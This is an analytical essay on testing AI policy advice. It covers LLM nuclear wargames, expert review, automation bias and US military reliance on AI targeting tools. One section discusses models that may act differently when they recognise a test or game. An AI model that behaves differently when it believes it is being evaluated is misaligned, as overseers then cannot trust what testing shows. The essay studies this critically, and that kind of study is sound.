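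GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently under a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, and its median peak on the ladder rose from 175 to 900. With so few games, chance alone would produce a split in wins at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

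Payne concludes that the models reason about credibility, deception and their opponents' beliefs in ways that strategists would recognise, but that they lack the strong human taboo against using nuclear weapons. He suspects that training on human preferences gave GPT-5.2 a restraint that a deadline could overcome. He calls the results "sobering" in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. He does not propose letting models make nuclear decisions, and he thinks such simulations can inform strategy only if researchers first establish where models do and don't reason like people.

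Panda and Reddie reply that games between models provide data about models, not about crises between human leaders. Payne partly agrees, since he presents the work as a study of "machine psychology". Keay, in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, is more hopeful and argues that AI simulations could help leaders question their assumptions before a real crisis.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more specific criticism, about accidents in Payne's game. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more extreme one, and accidents never made an action milder. The post points out that this rule caused two of the three full-scale wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other. Payne explains this in the text but still attributes both wars to GPT-5.2 in his totals.

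The title of Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) fairly describes what the models did, but the rules gave them reasons to do it. After each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated more, in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory unless the concession changed the opponent's later moves. Threats against cities counted in full only after someone had used a tactical nuclear weapon. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate.

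Payne reports strong support for the strategist Herman Kahn's idea that the side more willing to escalate gains leverage. The scoring rule already assumed this, so any other result would have been surprising.

Payne answers a similar objection, that the Cold War setting primed the models, by pointing out that they behaved very differently under the same conditions. This shows that the setting didn't dictate every move, but the rules could still have pushed all three models towards escalation. In one game, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons. Payne's rules still produced a winner and a loser, although many governments would consider this game the best result of the tournament.

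The other studies also suggest that the setting affects a model's choices. In the New Lines simulations, the reasons ChatGPT 5.2 gave for its choices were mostly about stability and cooperation. Wolfe's prompt penalised escalation, and the AI stayed below open conflict. These games differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the rules, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since. Still, a claim that a model is "hawkish" is hard to judge without knowing what its game rewarded.

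### Models that recognise a game

A model may also behave differently if it recognises an exercise. It might take nuclear war lightly because nobody will die, or act with unusual care because someone is testing it. Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation, but they named the countries after colours, which is a strong hint that the scenario was not real.

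Lamparth and colleagues tried the opposite, stressing to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing, and found no detectable effect. This is weak reassurance about current models, and a model that had already recognised the game would have had no reason to react. B's official can send the same dossier once as a game and once as an ordinary request for advice. If the answers differ, the game's results are a poor guide to the model's advice in normal use. If they match, the model may still have recognised both as tests.

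### Advice that survives a change of rules

B's official can't find out which rules are right for a game about A, but can test how much the advice depends on the rules chosen. Before running any games, the official should write down the options and several sets of rules, and ask a colleague who disagrees with the memo to write at least one of those sets.

Suppose B would lose 100 points from a blockade, 5 from the pact and 3 from a fuel stockpile. The stockpile would halve the loss from a blockade. The chance of a blockade starts at the memo's 15%. The table shows B's average loss under four sets of rules.

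| Rules | Sign the pact | Stockpile fuel | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pact deters half of blockades | 12.5 | 10.5 | 15 |
| The pact deters 80% of blockades | 8 | 10.5 | 15 |
| The pact deters half, but A hurries to act before the ally's base is ready, which adds 7.5 points of risk | 20 | 10.5 | 15 |
| The pact deters half, and A takes a stockpile as preparation for war, which raises the risk to 25% | 12.5 | 15.5 | 15 |

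In the first row, for example, the loss from signing is 7.5% of 100, plus 5, or 12.5. The official can and should calculate these numbers without a game, because a game that only returns them adds no information beyond its own rules. Playing is useful for finding moves that the table lacks. The team playing the ally might station ships in B's harbours until the base is ready, which could remove the danger in the third row.

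The official then has the model advise B under each set of rules, changing one rule at a time and repeating the runs as in a paired-prompt test. Drawing on Payne's game, the official can remove a deadline, let a concession bring some benefit, or allow accidents to calm a crisis as well as worsen it. A few games with human players would show whether people find moves that the model never tries.

For each set of rules, the official records what the model recommended and which change reversed it. In the table, stockpiling beats doing neither under the first three sets of rules but does worse under the fourth, so an official who stopped after three would have called it a safe choice. A useful record would therefore be "stockpile fuel, unless A would take it as preparation for war". The ministry would then know what to investigate next, for instance how A reacted when other neighbours built up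 their reserves.

Advice that survives every set of rules doesn't depend on any of the assumptions the official varied, but it may still depend on one that stayed fixed. All four sets here start from the memo's 15%, and none allows A's navy to act without orders. Surviving nine sets out of ten doesn't mean the advice has a 90% chance of being right, because that share depends on which ten sets the official chose to write.

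Because of the CSIS benchmark, the official had reason to check whether a model favours pacts whatever the situation. Such a model will look robust here too, so signing a pact should be clearly wrong under at least one set of rules.

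## Putting the answer to human experts

After the wargames, B's ministry has narrowed its question to whether A would see a fuel stockpile as preparation for war. The obvious people to ask are specialists who have studied A for decades, and many officials would trust their verdict on the memo more than any other check. B's official should first ask what these specialists have shown they can do.

### What entitles experts to judge

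Philip Tetlock's long study of political predictions is the best-known test. As he and Dan Gardner explain in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made some 28,000 predictions on matters such as inflation, elections and the risk of war in Korea. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicts more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives a total of more than 82,000 predictions, probably because it counts each possible outcome separately. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts rated three possible outcomes for each question, and three times 28,000 is about 84,000.

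The better experts differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking, not in their qualifications, political views or access to secrets. Tetlock called the worse group hedgehogs and the better group foxes. Hedgehogs applied one big idea to many subjects and were quick to call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources and methods, and often argued against themselves. Hedgehogs did worse than chance, while foxes beat chance and sometimes the simple rule, though not by much. B's official can look for foxes by reading what potential reviewers have already written about A. The same test is useless for the AI memo, because a language model will add as many caveats as the user requests.

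Later research was more encouraging. It showed that some people do have good political judgement, but a professorship is weak evidence of it. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. The winning team, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, identified the first superforecasters and found that people can learn to forecast better. Welton Chang and co-authors reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

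Critics reply that expertise involves more than forecasting. The economist John Cochrane, answering Gardner and Tetlock in the Cato Unbound exchange, argued that economists mostly make conditional forecasts, about what will happen if a government adopts a policy. He thinks hedgehogs are better at this, because a few sound principles keep them from getting lost in detail. His example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down.

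Cochrane has a point that is relevant to the memo's claim that a pact would halve the risk of a blockade. Someone could understand deterrence well and still fail to predict whether A will attack this year, because so many other things affect A's decision. But Friedman's success is a single example chosen afterwards, and hardly anyone scores conditional forecasts. Cochrane himself thinks people are even worse at predicting cause and effect in politics than in economics, citing American foreign policy as evidence.

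Reviewers can be valuable without being good forecasters. A specialist on A may know that its coastguard answers to the interior ministry rather than the navy, or that its last president announced a blockade and never carried it out. B's official can check facts like these once someone mentions them.

### How far competent analysts diverge

Suppose the official asks a statistician whether the memo's finding about past pacts is sound. Would another equally good statistician give the same answer?

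Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data and asked them to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. A later analysis covered 1,253 statistical models from 71 of the teams, and the estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. No two teams made the same major decisions. The researchers' methodological expertise didn't explain the spread, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*.

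Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one, because they could choose between measures of immigration and among six policy areas, including pensions, housing and healthcare. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, welcome his call for clearer hypotheses but respond that social scientists commonly face this situation, with a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. B's official is in the same position with the claim about past pacts. Deciding first what counts as an attack or a pact should reduce the disagreement, though probably not eliminate it.

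The researchers had also said beforehand whether they wanted tougher or looser immigration laws. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) compared these views with the results. Of the estimates from anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of those from pro-immigration teams. Five choices about method, such as which countries to include, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the groups' average estimates.

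This finding is disputed. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, argue that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the finding, and that the effect is no longer significant once they correct the error. Breznau and Borjas (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that nothing in the critique warrants a correction. Only nine of the teams were anti-immigration, and the difference between the average estimates was small until Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines. It seems safest to treat the effect as unproven. Miao and colleagues compared their AI agents with this human gap, so their figure of 72% is also less certain, though the agents' bias doesn't depend on the human gap.

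A broader study does not depend on one controversial topic. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyse the data for each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. The reanalysts unanimously supported only 34 of the 100 claims. Those who rated their own expertise highly agreed with the original results no more often than the others did.

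If each reanalysis had an independent 74% chance of supporting the original claim, all five would do so about 22% of the time. The actual figure was 34%, which suggests that some claims hold up better than others. Claims from observational data, the only kind available on wars, held up less often than those from experiments. B's official should therefore ask several analysts to test the finding about pacts separately. Preferably, they should not see the memo's result, because Aczel and colleagues acknowledge that the original papers may have influenced their reanalysts.

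### How to run the review

The official needs written criteria before anyone reads the memo, but general ones are of little use. GSSR's *From Laboratories to Language Models*, an article in a Georgetown University security journal, discusses Directive 203, an American intelligence standard that instructs analysts to use all relevant information and assess plausible alternative hypotheses. These instructions are sensible, but it is hard to prove that someone has broken them. A better criterion for the memo would be "names at least one observation that would count against the claim", because two strangers could apply it and usually agree.

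Reviewers should score evidence, inference and values separately. The evidence score covers whether the supporting facts are accurate and complete enough, and the inference score covers whether the conclusion follows from them. For values, the reviewer records which priorities the advice assumes and whether the memo states them, without marking those priorities right or wrong. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which describes a scoring system for AI policies and draws on interviews with 24 experts, concludes that a value-neutral framework is impossible. One expert objected to treating industrial policy as a goal, saying it is only a tool. Separate scores don't remove such disagreements, but they keep reviewers from mistaking them for disputes about facts.

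The official should choose reviewers from rival schools, such as a hawk and a dove, because each is likely to rate a memo more highly if they agree with it. Borjas and Breznau describe an experiment in which psychologists reviewed manuscripts that were identical except for their conclusion about the well-being of student activists. Left-leaning reviewers gave the manuscript higher ratings when its conclusion was more favorable to the activists. Norwegian researchers showed a similar preference when they judged the design of a fictitious study.

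Hiding the conclusion from reviewers helps. In the immigration study, four or five other researchers scored each team's method from a description, without seeing the team's results. B's official could remove the recommendation from the memo and ask reviewers whether the rest supports signing, refusing or neither. This won't catch every bias. Moderate teams in that study got the best scores, but Borjas and Breznau point out that the reviewers may simply have preferred conventional methods, and that an unconventional method may be closer to the truth.

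Each reviewer should also study the dossier and write down a recommendation and a probability before seeing the AI's answer. The official can then see which reviewers changed their minds after reading it and ask which argument persuaded them.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how language models answer questions about international conflicts, has a good design to copy. Two people independently scored 50 pairs of answers, following a plan fixed in advance and without seeing any model's assessment. Half the pairs were chosen at random, and half were those on which two AI judges disagreed most. A ministry that does the same can see how its reviewers perform on both ordinary and difficult cases. The raters were master's students in language processing, so their scores are not evidence of what foreign policy experts would think.

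Finally, the official should hide who wrote what by mixing the AI memo with memos from human analysts, all of similar length and in the same format. People often can't tell AI writing from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews a study in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

The official can check whether the disguise worked, as *MedCaseAgent* (2026) does for medical reports. Thirty-two clinicians each read five pairs of reports and said which report seemed to come from an AI and, separately, which they preferred. Most did not consistently spot the AI's report. But a clinician had to be right on at least four of the five pairs to count as consistent, and someone who can recognise AI writing 70% of the time would miss that threshold in 47% of attempts. Pooling all 160 judgements is a more sensitive test. Guessing would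 produce about 80 correct answers, so more than about 92 would suggest that the disguise had failed.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two reviewers read 100 memos. Each calls 80 of them sound, and they give the same verdict on 80 of the 100. Their agreement is weaker than it looks, because each reviewer rejects 20 memos and only 10 of those are rejected by both.

| | Second reviewer: sound | Second reviewer: unsound | Total |
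|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: sound | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First reviewer: unsound | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the reviewers had handed out the same numbers of verdicts at random, both would have said "sound" on 64 memos (0.8 × 0.8) and "unsound" on 4 (0.2 × 0.2). Chance alone therefore produces agreement on 68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers achieved:

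kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Each reviewer rejected 20 memos, but they had only ten rejections in common. The low score reflects that disagreement, which matters to the ministry. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If each reviewer had called 50 memos sound and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would have been 0.6.

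Values around 0.38 are not unusual for difficult judgements. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.31 between two people who rated the relevance of 280 papers. Agreement between a person and an AI model was much lower, from −0.008 to 0.172. Both people gave 31 papers the top rating, and Claude gave it to only six of those. Claude therefore applied a different standard, though not necessarily a worse one. A high kappa doesn't prove that reviewers are right, because they may all follow the same expert.

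### Reviewing claims 5 and 6

Claim 5 of the memo is that A's leaders find the status quo tolerable. The memo gives no evidence for it, so both reviewers should give it zero out of three for evidence, whatever they believe about A.

Suppose the official asks the model for its reasons and gets the answer that A has made no new territorial claims in five years and that A's trade with B has grown. Both claims are correct, and both reviewers raise the evidence score to two. The reviewer who fears provoking A gives the inference a three, but the one who fears looking weak gives it a one, because a government waiting for its fleet to be ready would behave the same way.

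The official can use that difference to decide what to look for next, which is something a government would do only if it were waiting rather than contented. Building landing ships may be an example, so the 12 ships the official confirmed are now relevant to claim 5, although the memo never connected the two. They don't settle the claim, because A might want them for a dispute with someone else.

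The evidence for claim 6, that B should sign, can be no better than the evidence for the claims before it. Any reviewer should give the inference a low score, because the memo leaves out the pact's drawbacks and the alternatives to it.

Reviewers might still disagree even if better arguments repaired the inference. One may think a blockade would be 30 times as bad as the pact's drawbacks, well above the memo's threshold of about 13. Another, who cares more about B's autonomy, may think it would be only five times as bad. Neither has made a mistake about A. Averaging their scores would hide a choice that B's government has to make.

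### What a high rating proves

In *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026) report that senior military strategists preferred an AI's plans to human ones. A panel of 47 officers gave the AI system's plans an average of 8.42 out of 10 and the human experts' plans 7.89. The AI's plans won 62.3% of comparisons with human plans. The system also beat GPT-4 and Claude 2, but those models date from 2023, so this is weak evidence of how it compares with current ones.

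The comparison with people has deeper problems. Imanov and colleagues don't describe hiding who wrote each plan. The panel appears to be the same 47 officers who annotated the training plans, since both groups have the same ranks and average experience. Training also rewarded the system for plans that experts preferred. High marks from such a panel may therefore mainly show that the system learned what its judges prefer.

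Most of the test cases were historical, and the training text included campaign histories from 1900 onwards. Imanov and colleagues describe a training text of 2 billion tokens (word fragments) but say the system processed 2.048 trillion, which would mean about 1,000 passes over the same material. A system trained like that could have memorized the outcomes of many test cases.

The statistics are also inconsistent. The printed averages and spreads, with 47 ratings for each system, give an overall test statistic of about 34 rather than the reported 47.3. The gap between the AI and human plans would not be significant on the follow-up test that Imanov and colleagues name, though it would be in a simpler comparison of those two groups alone. Outsiders can't resolve this because the model weights and some of the training data are secret.

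*GDPval*, published by OpenAI in 2025, used a better design. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations compared AI work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human work in just under half of the comparisons. The occupations did not include military strategy or diplomacy.

*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025) is closer in subject. In it, three experts ranked human and AI recommendations on Chinese social security, also without knowing who wrote them. The researchers set no criteria, to keep their own standards from affecting the rankings, and asked the experts to comment on each recommendation's strengths and weaknesses. This is a reasonable way to learn what experts care about. But a ranking can't show whether an expert preferred a recommendation for its evidence or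 for its politics, and three people are too few to represent a divided field.

Experts can also rate AI work highly while finding more errors in it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI and human reviews of scientific papers. GPT-5.2's reviews matched or beat those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. The AI reviewers' points tended to be more significant than the human reviewers' but were less often correct. A scientist can usually check a criticism against the paper's data. But if a model raises an important objection to B's pact that is mistaken, the experts judging it may see its importance and have no way to discover the mistake.

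### Red teams and other structured methods

Some ministries use more formal procedures to challenge an analysis. Their record is thinner than their popularity suggests.

A red team is a group that attacks a plan or plays the opponent. B's official could ask one to defeat the pact, for example by finding how A might blockade B before any ally arrived. An obvious flaw is good evidence against a plan, but a red team that finds nothing may just lack imagination. Its members also need to believe their own objections. Charlan Nemeth and co-authors found in 2001 that sincere dissenters improved a group's solutions more than people assigned to play devil's advocate did.

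Organisations can also ignore the result. In the Pentagon's Millennium Challenge exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper led the opposing force and sank much of the American fleet in simulation. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do next.

In the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists several explanations in a table and marks which pieces of evidence are inconsistent with each. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. For claim 5, the explanations might be that A is content, that A is waiting for its ships, and that A's leaders disagree among themselves. Growing trade fits all three, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them.

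The method disappointed in a direct test, although it sounds like a good way to avoid seeing only what one expects. In a 2018 study with known correct answers, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts trained to use it with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Making each analyst's probabilities add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts reduced the error by 61%. This was one artificial task, but B's ministry could easily copy the arithmetic. The table still seems worth drawing up to help notice evidence that fits every explanation, as long as nobody treats it as proof.

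GSSR suggests testing such techniques cheaply by having language models use them and checking whether the models' forecasts improve. Techniques that help a model might not help a person, but researchers could run thousands of trials.

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. Gardner and Tetlock proposed something similar in Cato Unbound, imagining advocates of rival policies stating in advance which results would make them say "I was wrong". They acknowledged that a referee whom all sides trusted would be hard to find.

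In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published a test of the idea with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. They spent weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. Neither group moved much towards the other, and the answer to one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

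Even so, people who can't agree may at least find out why. B's two reviewers could decide now that an order for more landing ships would count against claim 5, and that a cut in A's naval budget would count in its favour. Each should write down how much either event would change their confidence in the claim. If neither can name anything that would change their mind, B's official learns that waiting for more evidence is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

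### When the AI may know more than its reviewers

All these procedures work only if the reviewers can recognise a good answer. That is less safe to assume now that AI forecasters do about as well as the best human forecasters in some tournaments. A model might detect a pattern in A's behaviour that no specialist has noticed, and its advice would then look wrong to competent, honest reviewers.

This has happened in the board game Go. In 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, the AI system AlphaGo played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo won, and players now admire the move. But a game of Go ends within hours and has a clear winner. If B's reviewers reject the model's advice and B drops it, nobody will find out what it would have achieved.

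Goldman's ratio shows how much a rejection should count. Suppose that, for familiar kinds of advice, reviewers reject 80% of the bad and 20% of the good. A rejection is then four times as likely if the advice is bad, so an official who started at even odds should now see an 80% chance that it is bad. When advice is unlike anything the reviewers met in their training, they might reject 90% of the bad and 75% of the good. The ratio falls to 1.2, and a rejection raises the chance that the advice is bad only from 50% to about 55%. These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones without an outside test.

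The official may learn more from the reviewers' reasons than from their verdict. If a reviewer points out that the draft treaty doesn't oblige the distant power to send ships, the official can check this in the text, and the objection holds however much else the model knows. If the reviewers' only reason is that no serious strategist would advise such a thing, either the model or the reviewers could be wrong.

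## Keeping independent checks in institutions

B's official has now spent weeks on a single memo. A ministry that receives fifty AI memos a month won't repeat that work unless its rules require it, especially if it bought the AI to save time. The US military is probably the best-documented institution under this pressure, although most of the public evidence concerns AI that helps choose targets, a very different task from advising on alliances.

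### How far dependence has gone

The Pentagon released an AI strategy in January 2026. As Kane and Chaudhry explain in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), it created a board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a statute imposes them. It also directed the armed forces to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release. A presidential memorandum repeated the one-month target in June, but a month is far too short to score a new model on 100 forecasts. The memorandum lists assurance, which means making sure that AI is reliable and controllable, as one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it assigns no office or funding to the work.

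Officials have publicly confirmed that US Central Command used the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran. Maven is a Palantir platform that gathers satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence for planners. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a Palantir video that the whole department has Maven. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

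The evidence for how Anthropic's Claude was used comes mostly from unnamed sources. Lyngaas reports for CNN that, according to such sources, Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon has since said that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", which confirms that it had used them but not what it used them for.

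The Pentagon took longer than planned to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the day before the war began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using the company's products. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported a new target date for classified work. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* puts the official end about eight months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. An appeals court upheld that designation, but another court sided with Anthropic over wider federal restrictions.

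Unnamed people told the BBC that staff were still using Claude for analysis and for operations against Iran the week before the Pentagon's statement. The story, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, also quotes Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former defence official, who said that such tools are "not just plug and play". Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, disagrees in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, saying that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have taken over without disrupting operations. He has a commercial interest in saying so, since Palantir sells a platform on which customers can switch models. Both could be partly right, because connecting a new model may be quick while testing it and learning its weaknesses is slow.

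Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026) explains how such dependence sets in. A private platform first filters what its users see, then ranks what looks urgent. Outsiders can't easily inspect the filtering or the ranking, and eventually nobody wants to remove the platform for fear of losing the picture of the war it provides. The article offers an argument rather than data, but the Anthropic dispute fits it fairly well.

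The supplier may also not know how its model is being used, in which case it can't test the model for that use. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists (*The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*). Anthropic also learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan a raid into Venezuela in January.

### When a signature stops being a check

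Hegseth told senators in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Even if that is true of every strike, a person's approval is a check only if that person could have noticed a mistake.

On 28 February, two American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 123 children by Bloomberg's count. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* retells what unnamed current and former officials told Bloomberg about how the school came to be on the target list. The main military database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although satellite images showed that walls had separated the school from the base by 2017. Some analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but they recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database.

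Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to officials, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing shows its software was to blame. If both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on Maven for checks that Palantir thought the staff were doing. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the Pentagon has not published its investigation and that the reporting doesn't establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

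A careful officer who looked the site up in the main database before approving the strike would have found the same error there, so the officer's signature would have added no new information. The officer needed a different source, such as a recent photograph, enough time to look at it, and the authority to reject the strike.

Time for checking is getting scarce. Sankar says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the work per strike has fallen from four hours to about 14 seconds. These are a vendor's figures, and they describe planning, so other people may still spend longer approving each target. But approval takes people's time, and the system's main selling point is that it saves time. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,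 critics warn* that witnesses at a September hearing in Washington warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions.

### Who follows wrong advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in a national security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds of seven or ten seconds each.

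In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Because there were two possible answers and the advice was wrong about half the time, the adviser must have disagreed with them in roughly half the rounds. They therefore seem to have switched to the adviser's answer in nearly half of those rounds.

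The estimated chance that people would change an answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. If so, a ministry that gives its staff a half-day course could make them overconfident too. But the percentages include changes for the better as well as for the worse, since the advice was often right. Very few people had the highest level of knowledge and experience, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

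Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier study. When the AI's advice was wrong and participants could see enough of the aircraft to know it, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for the public. Military training may explain this encouraging result, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would give. Kahn and colleagues adjust for this and still find a difference in how often the two groups followed wrong advice.

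They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, but this figure is probably misleading. Judging by the number of trials, they seem to have counted nearly every easier round with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with the participant. A participant who started with the right answer and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

Wrong AI answers can mislead experienced experts too. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and co-authors, 27 radiologists rated mammograms that came with a rating supposedly made by an AI. When that rating was correct, about 80% of the radiologists' own ratings were too. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right 46% of the time and the least experienced 20%. The radiologists saw the rating before giving their own, whereas the cadets had to commit to an answer first. The tasks differ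 too much for a direct comparison, but the order may matter a lot.

All these people had a picture in front of them that contained the answer. An official reading about B's pact has nothing like that, so the AI's answer could easily sway the official more than it swayed them.

In January 2026, researchers at the Wharton business school described what they call "cognitive surrender". According to Defense One, they found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Defense One doesn't report how large the effect was. If people do rely on answers they know are wrong, warning them that a model makes mistakes won't help much.

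Skills can also fade. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and co-authors studied 19 experienced doctors at Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell from 28% before its introduction to 22% afterwards. Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes may have contributed to the drop. No comparable measurement seems to exist for intelligence analysts, whose skill is harder to score.

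### Reliability, attention and Pfaff's "fit"

Pfaff draws on the philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors to argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because users stay alert when a system fails often but stop checking when it rarely does. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that supports this. It covered studies in which people made more errors from not checking when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

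Whether the better system is actually more dangerous depends on how much attention it costs. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong and c the share of those errors that people catch. The share of errors that get through is

missed errors = e × (1 − c)

Suppose an older system is wrong 4% of the time and its users catch 80% of the errors, so 0.8% of its answers are uncaught errors. A new system is wrong only 2% of the time, but its users have relaxed and catch only 20% of the errors, so the share of uncaught errors doubles to 1.6%. If the old system had been wrong 10% of the time, that share would have been 2%, and the new system could not do worse even if its users caught nothing. A more accurate system therefore lets more errors through only for some combinations of error rates and catch rates. This is more likely to happen when a ministry responds to a better system by using it for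 ten times as many decisions.

Pfaff proposes judging the whole team of people and machines instead of the model alone. He calls the standard "fit" and splits it into three parts. The first is whether the team detects the relevant facts and presents them intelligibly, without excessive cost. The second is whether its explanations are plausible and sensitive to context. The third is whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether the team revises its views and improves in response to feedback.

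This describes the problem better than a reliability score does, because a model that is right 98% of the time is little help if nobody on the staff dares to contradict it. But judging fit doesn't solve the lack of an outside test. A team that lowers its estimate of the chance of a blockade from 15% to 8% after a quiet month may be learning, or A may be lulling it. B may never know whether its pact deterred anyone. This limits Pfaff's comparison of his standard with that of predators, which only need to catch enough prey to survive, because a predator knows whether it has eaten.

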